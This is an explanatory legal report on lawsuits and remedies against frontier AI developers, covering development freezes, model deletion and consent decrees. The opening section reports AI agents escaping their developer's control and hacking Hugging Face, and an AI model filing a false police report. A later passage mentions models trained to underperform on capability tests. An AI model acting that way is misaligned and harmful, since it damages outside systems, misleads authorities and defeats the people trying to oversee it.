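The plaintiffs rely on public nuisance, an old doctrine against activities that harm a whole community's health or its use of property. Swenson reports that they accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems. Their best precedent is probably a 2017 decision in which a California appeals court held three paint makers liable under this doctrine for promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. AI executives have also described the dangers of their product at length. But in the paint case, the lead was already on the walls of particular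 houses, and the plaintiffs were cities and counties. Other courts have refused to extend the doctrine that far, including Oklahoma's Supreme Court, which threw out a judgment against the opioid maker Johnson & Johnson in 2021.

The hacking claims are much stronger because the break-ins have already happened. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in a separate case, adds that hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days in the July 2026 break-in. OpenAI learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. It has since admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

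However, a judge could respond to hacking with a narrower order, such as one requiring developers to test models on computers with no route to the internet or to have people watch the tests. The plaintiffs say that would not be enough because the companies have no reliable way to control their systems. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, accepts that developers do not fully understand their models but replies that this does not prove they cannot control them. People also use aircraft and medicines that they cannot fully predict.

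The evidence also varies by defendant. The complaint by Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs opens with incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. A judge would want separate proof against Google, Meta and SpaceX before halting their work.

### Does a future catastrophe count?

California's statute lets a court stop anyone who "proposes to engage" in unfair competition, so the plaintiffs do not have to wait for a disaster. They still have to persuade the judge that a disaster is likely enough to justify an order, and they rely on the companies' own statements to show this.

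AI developers' statements about catastrophic risk are useful in court because a party's own words are generally admissible against it. In 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic warned investors that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be too great for the whole insurance industry to cover. A Google DeepMind paper said that artificial general intelligence could plausibly arrive by 2030 and cause harms that "permanently destroy humanity".

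These warnings are weaker evidence than they seem. Amodei was talking about AI as a whole, not about Anthropic's next model, and companies selling shares have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of. The complaint also quotes a 2015 remark by Sam Altman that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world". An activist who had earlier asked a federal court to keep ChatGPT out of Hawaii quoted the same remark in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, but conceded that Altman was probably joking. Executives will also give fewer warnings if they expect to hear them quoted in court as confessions.

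Courts have stopped dangerous activities before anyone was harmed. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close a chemical-waste site that sat partly above an abandoned coal mine in the village of Wilsonville. The owner had state permits and nobody had been poisoned. But after a trial of more than a hundred days, the judges accepted expert evidence that the ground would sink and let the chemicals escape, and the owner had to dig up and remove the waste. The majority found the harm highly probable. One justice wrote separately that the more severe the possible harm, the less likely it needs to be for a court to step in, and the AI plaintiffs would like a judge to adopt that rule.

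In 1984, Judge John Sirica blocked a test in which University of California scientists planned to spray potato plants with bacteria they had genetically engineered to reduce frost damage. An appeals court upheld that part of his order in 1985 because the federal agency that approved the test had not properly assessed its environmental effects. The scientists carried out the test in 1987. The campaigners who sued had to prove only that the agency had skipped a step required by federal law, not that the bacteria were dangerous. Private AI developers do not need a federal agency's approval to train a model, so their opponents cannot bring the same kind of challenge.

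The best-known refusal concerned the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. Two men sued in Hawaii in 2008 to stop it because they feared it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The judge dismissed the case, mainly because the United States had helped pay for the machine but did not control it. An appeals court agreed in 2010 and added that speculative fear of future harm does not give anyone standing to sue.

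The AI plaintiffs are in a better position than the collider's opponents. The physicists who ran the collider studied the danger and concluded there was none, but the heads of several AI companies say the danger from AI is real. The AI companies are also within the court's reach, and their models have already broken into other people's computers. However, the plaintiffs' evidence for their largest claim is much weaker than the evidence in Wilsonville. Experts there could describe how the mine would collapse and where the chemicals would go, while AI experts disagree about whether a loss of control would be catastrophic.

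### Is training a model free speech?

The companies will probably argue that a freeze violates the First Amendment. American courts have treated computer code as a form of speech since the 1990s, and they are especially suspicious of orders that block speech in advance. A ban on developing a model could also keep researchers from running the experiments behind a scientific paper.

The plaintiffs answer that training a model is conduct, like running a chemical plant, and that the order they seek would leave researchers free to publish ideas. Courts allow more regulation of what code does than of what it expresses. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

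Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, has made such arguments against milder rules. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, the company claimed that Colorado's AI law compelled speech, and the Justice Department moved to join its suit. xAI also asked a court to block a California law on disclosing training data, and appealed when the judge refused. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* urged the appeals court to uphold the refusal on free-speech grounds. These cases offer the nonprofits limited support, because a duty to disclose information burdens a company far less than a ban on its research.

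In 1979 a federal court did stop a publication for fear of a catastrophe. The government asked it to prevent the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Judge Robert Warren granted the order, reasoning that mistakenly ruling for the magazine could contribute to nuclear annihilation. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. A statute specifically authorised injunctions to protect nuclear secrets, but the nonprofits have no equivalent for AI.

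### What would count as development?

An injunction has to be clear enough for a company to know what it forbids, or a judge cannot punish a breach. An injunction against "more capable" models is not clear, because a new model might write better code than its predecessor but give worse medical advice. A developer can also improve an existing model without retraining it, by giving it better tools or more time to work on each problem.

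The judge could replace the phrase with something measurable, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a model or a set of tests on which no new model may score higher than existing ones. But developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing power, and a company can train a model to score badly on the tests. The ban on AI-directed research would be even harder to define, because a researcher may ask an AI system for ideas, let it run the experiments and then approve the results without much thought.

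Enforcement would require an expert monitor with access to the companies' data centres and internal records. The developers use computing sites in many states, and SpaceX does much of its training in Memphis, Tennessee. California's Supreme Court presumes that the Unfair Competition Law does not apply to conduct outside California. The plaintiffs could answer that executives in San Francisco and Silicon Valley make the decisions for most of the companies other than SpaceX.

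If the judge did grant a freeze, it could take effect quickly. In California, an appeal normally suspends an order to do something, but an order not to do something stays in force unless a higher court intervenes. A freeze on new models would probably be the second kind.

### Who should decide?

California judges can decline to use the unfair-competition law when a case would make them settle complex questions of economic policy. The companies have a strong argument that a freeze would raise such questions, because it would affect medicine, defence and the stock market, and would leave Chinese laboratories free to continue. They can also argue that the government is already dealing with the risk, since OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord in September that calls for developers to arrange outside safety checks. But EconoTimes points out that the accord has no mandatory timetable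 and no sanctions.

The plaintiffs argue that competition pushes each company to build more capable systems. An order binding all five at once would relieve some of that pressure, which the companies might struggle to do by themselves. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI down. A company that obeys a court order is much safer from that accusation than one that makes a private deal with its rivals.

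Most of these obstacles would be lower for a state. An attorney general does not have to show a loss of money or post a bond. If a California official shows a reasonable chance of winning under a statute that provides for injunctions, the court presumes the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. California's suit against OpenAI relies on the same unfair-competition law as the nonprofits' and is in the same court. Eight states that sued OpenAI in October want a judge to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

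Florida may already have got part of what it wanted without a court ruling. In September it asked the judge in its own case to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until they had more safeguards. The company was under pressure from several directions after the Hugging Face attack, so Florida's motion may not have been the main reason for the pause. The motion was still pending in mid-November.

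## Can a developer be forced to delete a model?

A US court or agency can order a developer to destroy a model. Since 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has obtained about ten such orders, all for small models or models that mattered little to the company's business. No court is known to have ordered a developer to destroy a large general-purpose model, although the New York Times has asked a judge to order OpenAI to do so.

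### What an order covers

In a typical case, a company collects data unlawfully and trains a model on it. Deleting only the data would leave the company with a working model, so the FTC demands that it delete the model too. Its first such order, against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, covered "any algorithms or equations" that came "in whole or in part" from the data. Lawyers call this remedy model deletion or algorithmic disgorgement. Disgorgement is the rule that a wrongdoer must give up its profits.

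For a large language model, that wording would cover the weights and every version the developer had adapted from them. It might also cover smaller models the developer had trained on the original's answers. The developer would keep its staff, chips and most of its code, so it could train a replacement on lawful data.

### The legal basis

The FTC relies mainly on its power over unfair and deceptive practices, which include breaking the promises in a privacy policy. It can ask a federal court for a permanent injunction, but in 2021 the Supreme Court held that the power to seek injunctions does not let the FTC recover money for past violations. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, argues that model deletion survives that ruling because it restricts future conduct and does not require a payment. No company has challenged the FTC on this question, because nearly all its privacy cases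 end in settlements.

Margot Kaminski, who reviewed the legal scholarship on deletion for the online law journal Jotwell, suggests that FTC commissioners may have been developing deletion orders as a substitute for the money they could no longer collect. This could explain why the orders became more common after 2021, but not the first one, which came in 2019.

Some orders also rest on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires a parent's consent before a company collects personal data from a child under 13.

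Copyright owners who win their case have a separate route, because section 503(b) of the Copyright Act lets a judge order the destruction of unlawful copies and of the articles used to make them. A law professor writing in Local News Matters gives the example of pirated vinyl records. A model that can reproduce a book word for word arguably resembles the equipment that presses the records. But the judge does not have to order destruction, and before ordering it must apply much the same test as for any other permanent injunction.

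### The orders so far

| Company and year of order | What the FTC alleged | What had to go | Agreed or imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Told Facebook users its app collected nothing that identified them, then collected it | The data and any algorithms derived from it | Imposed |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Misled users of a photo app about face recognition and the deletion of their photos | Photos, face data and the models built on them | Agreed |
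| Weight Watchers, 2022 | Collected children's data through a diet app without parents' consent | The data and any models built on it | Agreed |
| Edmodo, 2023 | Collected pupils' data without parents' consent | The data and any models built on it | Agreed |
| Ring, 2023 | Gave staff and contractors free access to videos from customers' homes | Older recordings, face data and, where technically feasible, models built on reviewed recordings | Agreed |
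| Rite Aid, 2024 | Used error-prone face recognition to look for shoplifters | Images of customers and any models derived from them | Agreed |
| Avast, 2024 | Sold browsing data after promising to block tracking | The data and any models or software based on it | Agreed |
| X-Mode, 2024; Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla, 2025 | Misused people's location data | The data and any models built on it | Agreed |

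The FTC decided the Cambridge Analytica case itself, in a written opinion cited in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Lee, 2025), although Wilf-Townsend calls the order a consent order. The company had already shut down, so the FTC has still never imposed deletion on a working company that fought the order.

The companies also lost little by giving up the models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information*, the FTC did not identify any model that Weight Watchers would have to destroy. Rite Aid had bought its face-recognition system from outside suppliers. Ring belongs to Amazon, but it sells cameras and doorbells, which do not depend on the models covered by the order.

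The FTC was more lenient when more valuable systems were involved. In 2019 it fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube but let it keep the recommendation algorithm trained on that data. Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented, partly for that reason. In 2023 the FTC accused Amazon of unlawfully keeping children's Alexa voice recordings. Amazon had to stop using deleted recordings to build or improve models, but could keep the models it already had.

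Under its current leadership, the FTC seems less interested in ordering deletion. In March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said that people see such orders as "the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, 2026). On the same day, the FTC settled with the dating site OkCupid without making it delete anything. In June, the FTC ordered an education company to delete unnecessary data after a breach affecting 10.1 million students, but Mealey's *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026) mentions no models. No new FTC order to delete a model seems to have become public since January 2025.

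The OkCupid case did lead to a deletion, though. In 2014 the site had given nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, a face-recognition company. The settlement did not bind Clarifai, but according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026), the company certified to the FTC in April 2026 that it had deleted the photos and told a member of Congress that it had deleted any models trained on them. The photos were about twelve years old by then, so the deletion is little evidence of how a company would treat a model it still depended on.

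### Copyright suits against large models

The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 and asked for the destruction of every GPT model trained on its articles. By early 2024, plaintiffs in four of sixteen copyright complaints over generative AI had explicitly asked for models to be destroyed, according to a count that Wilf-Townsend cites.

Courts have so far stopped well short of ordering a developer to delete a model. *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims*, from Farella Braun + Martel, describes how a federal judge denied a preliminary injunction against Anthropic in March 2025 over its use of song lyrics in training. Three months later, another judge ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had acquired lawfully, but had infringed copyright by downloading and keeping pirated ones. That case ended in a large payment, and NALSAR Tech Law Forum points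 out that the remedy applied to the stored books, not the models.

The clearest American victory for a copyright owner came against Ross Intelligence, a startup that built a search tool using material from Thomson Reuters' legal database. A federal appeals court upheld the ruling in September 2026, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. But Ross had already closed, and the judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports. A German court ruled in July 2026 that the music generator Suno had infringed copyright. Copyhype's *Friday's Endnotes* (2026) says Suno can appeal and mentions no order to destroy the model.

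Judges also disagree about whether a model contains the works it was trained on. In November 2025 an English judge held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures used to train it. A week later a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics they had memorised. The Munich view makes destroying a model easier to justify, since a judge could treat the weights as unlawful copies.

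The US government has sided with the developers. *Does Copyright Law Lose to National Security* (2026) reports that on 1 September the Justice Department urged the court hearing the New York Times case to reject broad theories of copyright liability. The judge does not have to agree, but the government's view would probably count for even more in a decision about destruction than it does on liability, because a destruction order must serve the public interest.

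### Is deletion out of proportion?

Wilf-Townsend's main objection is that the FTC's wording amounts to a "no bad bytes" rule, under which any amount of unlawful data requires deleting the whole model. Ordinary disgorgement takes only the profit that came from the wrong. The Cambridge Analytica order roughly met that standard, because the company had built its models largely on the data it took. Deleting a large language model can go well beyond that standard, because the unlawful data may be a tiny part of what the model was trained on. Wilf-Townsend calculates that Shakespeare's complete works would make up about 0.000009 percent of GPT-4's reported training data, and few of the model's users rely on it for Shakespeare.

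Suppose a model cost $1 billion to train, and 0.1 percent of its data came from a publisher's archive that the developer copied unlawfully. Measured by volume, the archive accounts for $1 million of the cost. But a model learns more from well-edited text than from the average web page, so suppose the archive was worth $20 million to the developer. Deletion would still cost the developer 50 times as much, because it would have to spend nearly $1 billion again to train a replacement on the remaining 99.9 percent of the data.

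The threat of deletion would also distort settlements. If the developer saw a 5 percent chance that a judge would order deletion, its expected loss would be $50 million, and it might pay the publisher close to that for an archive worth $20 million. Other owners of small parts of the data could then make the same demand.

Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue the opposite. A developer that keeps the model also keeps what it gained by breaking the law, including the licence fees it avoided and its head start over competitors that paid. If the worst outcome is a bill the developer can afford, copying first and paying later becomes a sensible business strategy.

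In the same example, suppose a licence for the archive would have cost $20 million and the developer has a one in ten chance of being caught. If it only has to pay the licence fee when caught, copying costs it $2 million on average and saves $18 million. The penalty would have to be $200 million to remove that saving. Deletion would cost the developer $1 billion, so a fine could deter it just as well without destroying a useful product. But if the chance of being caught were one in a hundred, the penalty would have to be $2 billion, and even deletion would be too weak.

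Utsunomiya and colleagues' argument therefore supports a penalty well above the licence fee more than it supports deletion. They also assume that training on copyrighted work without permission is unlawful, which American judges have not generally accepted. And in a Supreme Court case they cite, about a film that copied a play, the studio had to give up only the share of its profits that came from the copying.

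Wilf-Townsend argues that a judge deciding whether to order deletion should first estimate how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data. If most of it did, deletion would usually be fair. If not, the judge should ask whether the developer broke the law knowingly, how much harm the model would go on causing, and whether a milder remedy, such as a filter, would stop that harm. Wilf-Townsend compares an innocent developer to someone who accidentally builds a few inches over a neighbour's boundary. Courts often let such a building stand and make the builder pay for the land.

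Kaminski worries that this test would bring back the problem of valuing data, which deletion had helped regulators avoid. The objection matters most in close cases. Nobody needs a precise valuation to see that one novel contributes little to a frontier model, or that a face-recognition tool trained entirely on stolen photos gets nearly all its value from them.

### Who else would lose the model?

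Even a proportionate deletion order can harm the wrong companies, because several companies often contribute to one AI product. One company collects the data, another trains a general model, others adapt it, and thousands more build services on top of it. Lee argues that deletion often misses the company at fault and hurts others that did nothing wrong.

Rite Aid is an example of the first problem. The FTC objected to how the company used face recognition, which led staff to stop and search innocent customers, including a child. But the deletion requirement covered models derived from Rite Aid's own images, and Lee notes that these may not have included the model that made the false matches. The suppliers could keep selling that model. The order also banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years, which addressed the harm much more directly.

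The second problem would be far worse with a frontier model. If a judge ordered OpenAI to destroy a current GPT model over a dispute about newspaper articles, a hospital that used the model to summarise patients' notes would lose it too. If the judge gave customers several months to switch, OpenAI could use the time to train a replacement on lawful data. That would be reasonable if the complaint was about the data.

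### Can anyone really delete a model?

An alternative to destroying a model is to remove only what it learned from the unlawful data, which researchers call machine unlearning. This is hard because training spreads the influence of each document across billions of weights. The reliable method is to retrain the model without the data, which costs nearly as much as the original training. Some designs reduce that cost by splitting the data and training a separate model on each part, so the developer has to retrain only one of them. But the developer has to plan for this before training starts.

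Cheaper methods adjust the finished weights until the model stops producing the unwanted material. The material may still be in the weights, and a determined user may be able to extract it. Wilf-Townsend cites Google researchers who extracted more than 10,000 verbatim passages of training data from a version of ChatGPT. Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that even perfect unlearning would not make the original copying lawful. They are right about liability, but a judge could still accept unlearning as a way to prevent future harm and award money for past harm.

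A developer could also go back to a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training, and continue from there without the unlawful data. If the publisher's archive was used only in the last tenth of training, repeating that part would cost about $100 million, compared with $1 billion for repeating all of it. But developers usually mix their sources from the start, so this works best for data added late to give a model a particular skill. An expert quoted in CyberScoop's *The FTC's biggest AI enforcement tool?* said that AI systems are not designed to be rolled back in this way.

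Even if a judge orders full deletion, compliance is hard to prove. Copies of the weights may remain in backups, on employees' machines or with cloud providers. An inspector can confirm that a particular copy is gone but not that no other exists. The Weight Watchers order relied on a sworn statement, and whoever signs a false one can be prosecuted for perjury. That risk gives an honest company a strong reason to search carefully, but uncovering a hidden copy would still depend on someone inside the company reporting it.

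The model's abilities can also survive in its successors, since a company could distil it into a new model before a deletion order arrived. The FTC's "in whole or in part" wording may cover such successors, but a plaintiff would struggle to trace the unlawful data through several generations of models. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that once a court finds a model's training unlawful, it should presume that models derived mainly from it are tainted too, unless their developers prove otherwise. This seems fair for a developer's own later models, because the developer has the training records. It would be harsher on an outside company that bought synthetic data in good faith.

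If the developer has published the weights, deleting its own copies does not remove those that others have downloaded. Dissolution and withdrawal have the same limit. At most, a court could make the company ask known recipients to delete their copies, as Rite Aid had to ask third parties that had received its images.

### Deleting a model because it is dangerous

All of this concerns models with unlawful origins. A model trained entirely on lawful data could be far more dangerous, but no US statute clearly authorises anyone to destroy it for that reason. Section 503(b) applies only to copyright infringement.

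The FTC's power over unfair practices comes closest. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The Rite Aid case shows that a company's use of AI can be an unfair practice. Lee therefore sees two remedies under one name. One takes away the gains from unlawful data, and the other works like a product recall, which requires a hazardous defect but no wrongdoing. Recalls usually begin with warnings and repairs and become stricter only if those fail.

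The current FTC is unlikely to stretch its power that far. It cancelled its own 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing tool, and Hogan Lovells expects it to demand evidence of consumer harm before calling a practice unfair (*In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, 2025). A warning that a model might help someone build a weapon would probably not meet that standard.

A state could instead ask a judge to order deletion under the nuisance and unfair-competition laws that the plaintiffs in California are using. The judge would want to know why a narrower order, such as a ban on offering the model to customers, would not work. The best answer might be that an unused model can still be stolen. The European Commission's recall power does not expressly require the developer to erase the weights. Sanders and Casar's proposal to destroy superintelligent systems is not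 law.

Deletion also works less well against dangerous models than against models trained on unlawful data. A developer that has to delete a model trained on stolen photos can lawfully replace it only with one trained on other data. But if a model is dangerous because it is very capable, the developer can train another like it with the same data and methods unless the judge forbids that too. Deletion would also destroy evidence that investigators need after an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, when they have to study the model to find out why it behaved as it did. A judge might therefore do better to have the weights locked away under outside supervision, an order that could be reversed if the model proved less dangerous than the judge thought.

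## What can consent decrees and break-up orders impose?

A consent decree can put a company under a judge's supervision for years, with an outside monitor checking its work. A break-up order makes a company sell or separate part of its business. American judges have very rarely imposed one on a large company against its will. No frontier developer seems to be under a consent decree about the safety of its models. The closest thing is OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, which no court approved.

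### How a settlement becomes a court order

A consent decree is a settlement that a judge has turned into a court order. The government sues a company, often on the day it announces the deal, and the two sides ask the judge to approve their terms. The company accepts because a trial could end worse and because it can usually settle without admitting that it broke the law. The judge can reject terms that are unfair or harm the public interest but cannot rewrite them. In a federal antitrust case, the government must also publish the proposed decree and allow 60 days for public comment.

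In 1986 the Supreme Court held that a consent decree can require more than a judge could have ordered after a trial, as long as it stays within the scope of the lawsuit and serves the purpose of the law behind it. A developer could therefore agree in a decree to let an inspector watch its training runs, even if no statute gives anyone that right.

Many decrees appoint a monitor, an outside expert who is paid by the company and reports to the judge or the government. The company often has to file its own reports too. A decree may last for a fixed number of years or until the company has done what it promised. Either side can ask the judge to change the terms, but must show that the facts or the law have changed significantly and that the new terms suit the change.

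A company that breaks the decree is in contempt of court. The government must prove the breach by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, but it does not have to prove the original offence. The judge can then impose daily fines, as for breach of any other injunction, or extend the decree. Some decrees also set the penalty for each breach in advance, which leaves less to dispute.

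### Orders and agreements outside the courts

An agency consent order is also a settlement, but the agency issues it without a judge. Most of the FTC's model-deletion orders were agency consent orders. An attorney general can also make a private agreement with a company, and that agreement works much like a contract.

| | Consent decree | FTC consent order | Agreement with an attorney general |
|---|---|---|---|
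| Who approves it | A judge | The commissioners | Only the two sides |
| How long it lasts | A fixed term, or until the company has complied | Commonly 20 years | As long as the two sides agree |
| What follows a breach | Contempt proceedings before the same judge | A lawsuit for civil penalties, up to about $53,000 per violation in 2025 | A lawsuit to enforce the agreement |
| Who can change it | The judge | The commission, after hearing the company | The two sides together |

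The White House accord of September 2026, signed by Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, is weaker than any of these. It leaves the industry to regulate itself, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

### Facebook, Volkswagen and Bell

Facebook, now Meta, signed an FTC consent order that did little to change its behaviour. The FTC finalised the order in 2012, after accusing the company of sharing information it had told users they could keep private. Facebook had to run a "comprehensive privacy program" for 20 years and have an outside firm assess it every two years. The accounting firm PwC found the company's privacy controls effective in its assessment for the two years to February 2017. In 2018 the press revealed that Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. Facebook had known about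 the problem since December 2015, during the period PwC assessed.

In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking the order. According to the FTC, that was almost 20 times the largest privacy penalty any country had imposed before. But it was only about 9 percent of the company's 2018 revenue, and Facebook's share price rose when news of the deal leaked. A new 20-year order set up a privacy committee on the board and made the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, certify compliance every quarter. In 2023 the FTC accused Meta of breaking that order too, which Meta denied.

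Volkswagen's decree worked much better. The carmaker had sold nearly 600,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that cut pollution only during official tests. In October 2016 a federal judge approved a settlement worth up to $14.7 billion. By June 2019, Volkswagen had to repair or take off the road 85 percent of the cars with 2-litre engines, and it would have to pay $85 million for each percentage point it fell short. It met the target and paid American drivers more than $9.5 billion in total.

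A later decree and a guilty plea required Volkswagen to accept a monitor, the former deputy attorney general Larry Thompson. In 2018 he reported disagreements over documents the company had withheld or blacked out, but in 2020 he certified that its new compliance system was fit to prevent and detect fraud.

Volkswagen's main duty was easier to check than a duty to run a "comprehensive privacy program", because officials could count the cars. Volkswagen had also admitted the fraud, and most of its duties concerned cars it had already sold. The success of its decree is therefore weaker evidence that a decree can control a technology that is still changing.

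For more than two decades, a 1956 decree changed the conduct of AT&T, whose Bell System ran most of the American telephone network. The company had to license 7,820 existing patents for free and stay out of almost every business except regulated communications, so it could not sell computers. The economist Martin Watzinger and colleagues found in 2020 that the free licences led other companies to innovate more, but not in telephone equipment, where Bell could still shut out competitors, the problem that had prompted the lawsuit.

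The best-known count of repeat offences comes from a 2011 New York Times analysis of Wall Street firms that had settled fraud cases by promising the Securities and Exchange Commission never to break the same laws again. It found 51 cases over 15 years, involving at least 19 firms, in which the commission concluded that a firm had broken such a promise. The count leaves out firms that kept their promises, so it does not give a failure rate. The commission had not brought a contempt case against a large financial firm for ten years, so these firms had little reason to fear one.

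### What OpenAI promised

Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings could object to OpenAI's restructuring because her office oversees its nonprofit parent, which is chartered in Delaware. California Attorney General Rob Bonta could object because his office supervises charitable assets in the state, even those of a nonprofit chartered elsewhere. Both obtained concessions in return for not objecting. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), written by critics of the plan, counts 20. The main ones appear in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on 27 October 2025, and Delaware's terms are largely the same.

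| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to |
|---|---|
| Safety | The business's directors consider only the mission in safety and security decisions. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has an "effective approval right" over the business's actions in this area and can halt a release |
| The committee's chair | The chair does not serve on the business's board, but can observe all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors |
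| Control | The nonprofit alone appoints the business's directors, and must consent before the business changes its mission or sells itself |
| Independence | Most of the business's directors are independent of its management. Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, serve only on its board |
| Mission | The business has the same mission as the nonprofit and publishes the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, as its guide to carrying it out |
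| Reporting | The business publishes a progress report at least once a year, and its senior managers are available to meet California officials every quarter |
| Notice | California gets 21 days' warning before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker rights for itself or a headquarters outside the state |

Bonta announced that the concessions would ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025)). But the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. He would not tell Fortune (2025) whether the committee had ever halted a release. Keeping those powers was still a gain for the attorneys general, because OpenAI's original plan would have left the nonprofit with no say over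 safety.

Not For Private Gain points out several weaknesses. The September 2024 document that defines the committee's powers is not public. The Charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help it instead. This promise is not in the business's certificate of incorporation, so it may not bind the business. Other stockholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit will receive extra shares if the business's share price rises tenfold within 15 years, which gives it a financial reason to prefer speed to caution.

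The nonprofit's control also depends on a special class of shares. Under the memorandum, the nonprofit's board decides whether to give up those shares, and most of the board's members are also directors of the business.

OpenAI has at least formally kept its promise on separate directors. On 9 September 2026 the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as its second director with no seat on the business's board. That was about six weeks before the deadline, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published in autumn 2026 by a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI. The other nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors sit on both boards. The memorandum does not require the nonprofit to staff and fund the safety committee properly, although the review says it does. Such a requirement would have been useful, since a few part-time directors have to oversee a company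 with thousands of employees.

The committee's influence is hard for outsiders to judge because its proceedings are confidential. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it "cannot rule out" that the model had critical hacking abilities, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). The committee could have required such a delay, but outsiders cannot tell whether it played any part.

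### Who can enforce the agreement?

Only the two attorneys general have a clear right to enforce OpenAI's promises. California's memorandum has no end date and can be ended only if both sides consent. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, but the memorandum sets no penalties and appoints no monitor. If OpenAI broke a term, Attorney General Bonta would have to sue, prove the breach and persuade a judge to order compliance. OpenAI would be in contempt only if it then disobeyed that order.

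Bonta also depends on OpenAI for much of his information. The memorandum lets him hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review the major corporate changes that require 21 days' notice. He could not use that clause to send an engineer to inspect a training run.

The attorneys general can also sue if the nonprofit's directors neglect their duty to the mission. Not For Private Gain argues that this power would cover a safety committee that allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Such a case would be hard to win, because courts generally defer to directors who made an informed decision in good faith, and the state would need evidence of what the committee knew and why it acted.

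Private citizens have had little success. In April 2025, California refused to let Elon Musk sue OpenAI in the state's name, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), a filing in Musk's own lawsuit. A jury rejected that lawsuit in May 2026 because he had waited too long to file it, according to Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*.

### The call to reopen the deal

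Campaigners had wanted a tougher outcome. In the *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent to Bonta in April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked him to sue and have OpenAI's charitable assets transferred to an independent nonprofit. The petitioners pointed out that when nonprofit health providers became for-profit companies in the 1990s, California made them fund independent foundations with the full value of their charitable assets. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

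On 6 May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to revisit the agreement, citing evidence from Musk's trial. According to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), the coalition wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sold shares to the public, and it wanted Bonta to evaluate whether the nonprofit's governance and compliance with the memorandum were good enough to prevent conflicts of interest.

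In a second letter later that month, the coalition asked Bonta to investigate whether OpenAI had withheld from his office details of its contract with the chip company Cerebras. The *OpenAI Report Card* puts the contract at $20 billion. Sam Altman and two other OpenAI leaders held shares in Cerebras. That does not prove wrongdoing, since a company can approve such a deal fairly if the people with an interest in it disclose that interest and take no part in the decision.

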